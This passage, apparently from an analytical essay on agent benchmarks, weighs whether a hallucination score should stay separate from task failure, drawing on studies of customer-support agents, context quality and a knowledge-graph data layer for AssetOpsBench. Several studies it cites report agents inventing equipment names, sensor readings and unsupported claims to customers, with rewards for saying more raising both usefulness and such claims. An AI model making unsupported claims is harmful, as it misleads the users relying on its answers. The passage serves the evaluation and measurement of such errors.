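|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Precision and coverage of verified operator claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Precision and coverage of all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Coverage of verified operator claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |

Across these four versions, hallucination and usefulness correlate at about +0.98. Impossible tasks can't explain the positive sign, because both scores come from the same conversations. The rewards are a common cause that improves quality in one way and worsens it in another, since an agent that says more is more likely to include what the customer needs and also more likely to include something unsupported.

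Four points are very few, and addressing a customer's need is not quite the same as completing a task. The hallucination label is also broad enough to include violations of the company's rules for responses. Still, the result shows that a correlation near −1 across scenarios does little to predict what will happen when a developer changes the agent.

The trade-off isn't fixed either. Stoianov and colleagues later replaced a general penalty for breaking rules with specific checks for errors that human assessors had found, and added a penalty for ignoring the customer's need. These changes reduced hallucination from 12.3% to 8.1% and raised the share of responses that addressed the need from 60.5% to 70.5%.

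In a trial with real customers, two versions of the agent closed 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations without a human. Experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the reviewed conversations for the first version and 0.9% for the second. A company that looked only at the share of closed conversations would have missed most of the difference between the two versions.

### Poor context as a common cause

The case for a common cause rests on studies that change what an agent has to work with. In Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. Bousetouane kept the model fixed within each setting and varied the context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and reference material. The study has 300 evaluations of 25 turns each, with scores out of 10:

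| Context | Hallucination resistance | Tool use | Final score | Critical failures per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3.21 | 3.46 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 5.61 | 6.25 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Structured, with extra safety rules | 5.40 | 5.82 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

Better context improved all the scores, as we would expect if they had a common cause. The scores also moved together when the safety rules made performance slightly worse. The grounding score, which measures whether the context contains enough evidence for the agent's claims, had a correlation of 0.63 with hallucination resistance across the 300 evaluations.

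The poor and structured contexts differ in many ways, so the study can't show that grounding made the difference. The same evaluation software scored both the context and the behaviour, and Bousetouane works for the company that makes it. The final score probably includes hallucination resistance, which would create the same shared-term problem as the competition's composite. In a smaller test with written documents, hallucination resistance rose from 2 to 10 with better context, but a separate detector found no unsupported claims in any of the documents, even those written with poor context. It is unclear, then, what the hallucination score measured in that test.

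We can also estimate how much correlation a common cause would produce. If context is the only thing linking two scores, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with context. Bousetouane reports a correlation of 0.63 between grounding and hallucination resistance, and 0.40 between clarity of the agent's role and task success. If we treat grounding and role clarity as measures of context quality, the expected correlation between hallucination resistance and task success is 0.63 × 0.40, or about 0.25. The true figure could be higher, because imprecise context scores weaken correlations. But context as measured here would explain only a modest link between hallucination and failure across individual evaluations.

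### Changing the data layer under AssetOpsBench

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* applies the same idea to the competition's benchmark. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru moved the data from separate documents into a knowledge graph, a database that records machines, sensors and events along with the links between them. The language model now writes a query and the database counts the work orders, a task the model used to do itself.

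With GPT-4, the success rate on 139 questions rose from 65% to 82%. The benchmark's own task-completion score rose less, from 65% to 71% with GPT-4.1, and the two figures come from different judges. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru blame poor data access for many of the original failures, including invented equipment names and sensor readings. If they are right, hallucination should have fallen too, but they did not measure it, so the study supports only the part of the common-cause explanation that concerns task success.

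The data layer wasn't the only change. The first version of the new system succeeded on 55% of questions, below the original system's 65%, partly because its prompt gave the model the wrong names for database fields. Correcting those names raised success on questions about failure modes from 30% to 93%. The final figures come from a single run, after the prompt had been revised several times on the same questions.

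Work order questions had the highest hallucination rates in the competition. GPT-4o with the graph passed 32 of 36, whereas a Llama model had completed only 7 of 36 in the original benchmark. The models and scoring differ, but this suggests that awkward data access was part of what made work orders hard.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote a program that answers the questions without a language model. It failed only two of the 139, Q411 and Q424, the two competition scenarios with the highest hallucination rates. Both require grouping work orders into bundles. The program grouped them by date, but its bundles didn't match the expected answer. Some agents may have been marked as both hallucinating and failing because their bundles didn't match either, so a debatable answer key is another possible common cause.

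Other changes to the set-up also affect success. In the original benchmark, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 completed 65% of tasks when it could choose each step as it went, but only 38% when it had to plan everything in advance. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) added a check on the plan's format and stopped each run once the agent had enough information to answer. The share of tasks accomplished rose from 64% to 71%, while tool calls fell from 11.8 to 6.8 per run. Marking hallucinations in the runs from experiments like these would be a fairly easy way to test for a common cause.

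Missing data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stoianov and colleagues replaced their agent's search results with the right reference material for 207 conversations, and hallucination fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. That agent had already learned to rely on evidence, so it may have had little room to improve. But giving GPT-5.5 the entire reference collection also reduced hallucination only from 17.5% to 17.1%. Badave and colleagues likewise note in their analysis of Trajel that an agent can retrieve data and still hallucinate.

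### The competition entry with anti-hallucination instructions

The competition entry with explicit anti-hallucination instructions seems to test what happens when an agent tries to avoid making things up. Its score fell from 71.43 on the public scenarios to 45.45 on the hidden ones, and Patel and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused new errors.

However, other entries' scores also fell. The average drop in the planning track was 11.30 points, and an entry equivalent to the unchanged starter prompt dropped by 18.18. One entry in the execution track dropped by 27.28, more than the entry with the instructions. Some decline was likely anyway, because the organisers selected each team's best public score, which was probably partly due to luck.

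The entry also had no control, meaning a version identical except for the instructions. Its prompt was more than nine times as long as the starter prompt and included detailed guidance on using the tools. According to the organisers' outline, even the starter prompt included an instruction not to invent agents or tools. The public score of 71.43 is also odd, because the nearest possible scores with 11 pass/fail scenarios are 63.64 and 72.73. It would fit 5 passes out of 7, so some scenarios may be missing from it.

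Patel and colleagues describe their explanations of such differences as associations, not causal findings. Without a hallucination rate for the entry, we can't even tell whether the instructions reduced hallucination. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction lowered hallucination by less than three points.

In a better-controlled test of a related idea, Stoianov and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with and without a step in which it checks its draft for unsupported claims, using three runs. The check reduced hallucination from 17.5% to 15.8% (95% interval for the reduction, 0.6 to 3.3 points), but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need fell from 86.0% to 82.9%. If hallucination had been a major cause of unhelpful responses, that share should have risen. The organisers could run a similar test by adding one instruction to the starter prompt and running both versions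 several times on every scenario.

### Keeping, merging or dropping the sub-metric

Benchmark designers have three options for a hallucination score. They can keep it as a separate column, merge it into the failure score as one of the ways a run can fail, or drop it. Three questions help them choose:

| Question | How to check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it improve predictions of failure once difficulty is known? | Compare runs of the same scenario by similar agents | Keep | Consider merging |
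| Do both failures without hallucination and successes with it occur? | Count them, then have people read a sample | Keep | See below |
| Can one score change while the other stays the same or gets worse? | Change one part of the agent and measure both scores on the same tasks | Keep | Consider merging |

People need to read the runs to answer the second question, because judging errors can create apparent failures without hallucination and apparent successes with it. If failures without hallucination are common but successes with it never occur, hallucination is one kind of failure, and merging the two measures makes sense. If successes with hallucination do occur, merging would hide them or turn them into failures. A designer may want to count them as failures, for example in legal work, but should state that rule explicitly.

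A clear yes to any of the three questions is enough to keep the hallucination score separate. The score can be useful even if it doesn't predict failure, because an agent can complete a task and still mislead the user. If all three answers are no, the score can be merged without losing much. But a test that finds no difference counts as a no only if it had enough runs to detect one.

Dropping the score makes sense mainly when the label is unreliable, for example because human reviewers can't agree on it or because it mostly records whether the agent failed. Merging an unreliable label would add its errors to the failure score. It is usually better to fix the definition first and ask the three questions again.

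The competition's published averages don't answer the first question. They answer half of the second, because many failed runs had no hallucination mark, but they don't show how many successful runs had one. The scoring traces could answer both questions if they list each run's marks together. The third question requires a new experiment. Until the organisers have those answers, they should keep the hallucination score in a separate column and leave it out of the composite.
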